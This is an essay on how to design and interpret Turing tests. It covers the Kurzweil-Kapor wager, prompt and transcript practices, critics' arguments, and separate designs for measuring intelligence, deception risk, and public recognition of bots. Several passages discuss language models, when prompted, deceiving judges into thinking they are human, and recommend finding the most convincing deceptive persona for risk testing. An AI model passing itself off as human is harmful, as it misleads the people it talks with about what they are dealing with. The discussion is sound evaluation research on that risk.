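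The published rules of the wager between Kurzweil and Kapor do not specify how many of a session's three trials the computer has to pass. If it has to pass all three, a perfect imitator would succeed at most 18% of the time. If one is enough, it could succeed up to 92% of the time. The rules leave such details to a committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third member, or their representatives. The committee also chooses the judges "using its best judgment", so the rules do not specify whether they should be experts.

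A session of three trials takes 72 hours of interviews but produces only nine verdicts on the computer. The same hours would allow 864 five-minute games, about the number needed to show that a win rate is within five points of 50%. The wager is therefore a severe test of whether a machine can keep up an imitation, but a poor way to measure how often it succeeds. A test meant to do both could combine many short games with fewer long ones.

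In 2014 Kurzweil did not accept that the program Eugene Goostman had won him the bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found it lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. The bet's page still showed no winner in April 2026. In October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a pass before 2030 at 85%, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

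### Prompts, transcripts and scores

Experimenters should choose the prompt before the main games begin and publish it afterwards, together with the software's reply delays. If they keep changing the prompt while they collect data, the final score combines results from what are effectively several witnesses. The drawbacks are that they can't correct a weakness they notice in the first week, and that publishing the prompt gives fraudsters one that works.

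Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own prompt, partly so that other teams could repeat the procedure with a new model or in another language by making the same request. That prompt may not be the best one, so this method can underestimate what a determined person could achieve with the model.

Published transcripts are also valuable because companies withdraw models. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5, for example, but the transcripts of its five-minute games remain public. Participants must agree to publication, and someone has to remove personal details. The Finnish researchers share their original conversations only on request.

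The results should include the number of games and verdicts for each kind of witness. In a two-party test, readers can use these counts to calculate sensitivity and bias. The counts are easy to report, but precise estimates require more games with human witnesses.

A forced-choice test should also check its judges for bias. When GPT-4 acted as a judge for Zhao and colleagues, it strongly favoured the first of the two answers, while the human judges showed no such preference. Training a classifier on the texts, as that study did, would also help show whether a pass reflects the judges' limits.

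### What does a pass show?

Jones and Bergen think the test measures humanlikeness, specifically how well a witness matches the judge's idea of a person and avoids the judge's idea of an AI. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, not by showing how much they knew.

This explains how a machine can beat real people, but it makes "humanlikeness" a slightly misleading name for the score. If judges have a false idea of how people write, a machine can raise its score by writing less like real people. The score would also change if the judges' ideas changed, even with the same machine and human witnesses.

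Jones and Bergen also call the test a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive, since the model succeeds by making someone believe something false. Jones described it to UC San Diego as "a game about lying for the models". That is a fair description, but the models lied because their prompts told them to. A pass shows that a model can deceive people about what it is when instructed to, but not that it would do so unprompted or could talk anyone into handing over money.

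Temtsin and colleagues think it is premature to claim that a machine has passed the Turing test. They argue that researchers cannot accept or dismiss the imitation game as an answer to "Can machines think?" until somebody follows Turing's instructions faithfully. They add that the result may have commercial and legal consequences, because a pass could serve as evidence that a company has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, have disagreed about what AGI means in their contract.

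Turing's instructions are difficult to follow exactly because they leave so much open. Temtsin and colleagues had to decide on the practice session, the rooms and the number of games themselves, and they admit they can't be certain they did as Turing intended. Their judges identified the machine when it was one older model with an unhelpful prompt, which does not show that GPT-4.5 failed in San Diego. The Finnish test also had no time limit, and GPT-5.2 passed it.

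Temtsin and colleagues have a stronger case on the missing comparison, since neither the American nor the Finnish team ran the man-imitates-woman game with its own participants. The men in Temtsin's study deceived the judges in 57% of games. GPT-5 won 59% of its 15-minute games in the American study, but with different judges and a time limit. Anyone who wants to claim a pass on Turing's original terms should run both games with participants from the same study.

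Segersven and Henttonen treat the test as measuring whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social group. In an earlier imitation game between people, second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns, although they had grown up in Finland. Segersven and Henttonen therefore think that critics who dismiss passing as mere mimicry underestimate how much competence it takes to talk like an insider.

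According to one study conducted in Finnish, any result depends on at least four things: the model's competence in the area, its prompt, the knowledge that the human participants share, and the judges' understanding of AI. A pass is therefore weak evidence for any one of them. In that study, the judges' mistaken belief that a machine could not write colloquial Finnish probably explains much of the result. One way to isolate the model's competence would be to add human outsiders, such as fluent foreign speakers of Finnish, who also try to pass as locals. This comparison would still be imperfect, because judges may look for different faults in a foreigner and in a machine.

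Others want to retire the test. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that speakers at an October 2025 meeting at the Royal Society in London argued that people are too easy to fool. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence, and the philosopher Peter Millican thought that ELIZA had already undermined the test. Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, said that passing proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations.

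Elizabeth Gibney covered the Royal Society event for *Nature*. According to a summary by Wolsky, in *AI language models killed the Turing test*, researchers there said that people should ask what AI can do safely and usefully instead of whether it can mimic humans. A policy article in *Science* made a related case in August 2026. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a Cambridge University research centre, argues that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussions of AGI, although few researchers now use the test as a formal benchmark.

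These are good reasons not to use the test as a general measure of progress in AI. But the claim that people are easy to fool needs qualifying, since judges who know they may be talking to a machine recognise ELIZA nearly four times out of five. If people are easy to fool, that is a reason to keep measuring how often machines fool them.

### Three uses, three designs

Much of this dispute is about different uses of the same test. An experimenter may want evidence of intelligence, an estimate of how easily a model could deceive people, or a check on whether the public can recognise bots, and each purpose needs a different design.

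| | Evidence of intelligence | Deception risk | Public recognition of bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Skilled questioners | Untrained people like the likely victims | A representative sample |
| Machine's prompt | None with a human-written character | The most convincing one available | Those of bots people actually meet |
| Length | Hours | As long as the deception would take | A typical online exchange |
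| Main result | Win rate against motivated people | Pass rate, compared with a weak program's | Sensitivity, and errors about both machines and people |

A test meant to measure intelligence can mislead mainly because judges reward style and ignorance, which helps to explain how ELIZA could match GPT-4o. If people write the machine's persona, the machine also gets credit for their insight. Skilled judges with several hours could set problems and follow up the answers, but such judges are scarce, and the test would no longer use the non-experts whom Turing wanted. Even with such judges, a model can give itself away by knowing too much, so failing would be weak evidence that it lacks intelligence. A pass would also be only one piece of evidence, to weigh alongside tests that do not require the machine to imitate anyone.

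A test of deception risk should use untrained judges. Fraud victims usually have no expertise in AI, so expert judges would make the model look safer than it is. A persona that passes as human through slang and spelling mistakes is part of this risk, even though it would be a flaw in a test of intelligence. The tester should therefore look for the most effective prompt, as an attacker would.

Response bias has a different meaning here too. If trusting judges call every witness human, the pass rate doesn't measure the machine's skill, but those judges are still at risk of being deceived. Comparing the new model with a weak program shows how much of that risk is new. If ELIZA deceives 60% of these judges and the new model deceives 65%, most of the risk comes from the judges' trust.

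Ordinary judges know that they may be talking to a machine, unlike most people who are deceived by one outside a test. To avoid this, researchers could recruit people for an unrelated online task, let them chat with a hidden machine and ask them about it afterwards. This would be closer to real life, but it requires ethical approval and a careful explanation at the end, and each person can take part only once.

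Before choosing their model, Temtsin and colleagues rejected any chatbot that admitted to being a bot. That makes sense when the aim is to find a good imitator, but a study of deception risk should count such admissions, because they help protect people from being deceived.

To find out whether the public can recognise bots, researchers need a representative sample of people and a realistic selection of machines. Testing students against the most convincing persona would underestimate how well people recognise the clumsy bots they often meet. Errors about real people matter as much as errors about machines, because judges who were simply suspicious of everyone would catch many bots. The share of machines among the witnesses should be close to the share that people meet online, but if that share is one in twenty, the study needs 2,000 conversations to include 100 with machines.

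Such a study should be repeated regularly, because both machines and people's expectations change. Each round could include the newest models and a few unchanged witnesses, such as ELIZA and a model researchers can store and run themselves, like LLaMa-3.1-405B. If people become better at recognising the unchanged witnesses but not the new ones, the public has learned something and the machines have also improved.
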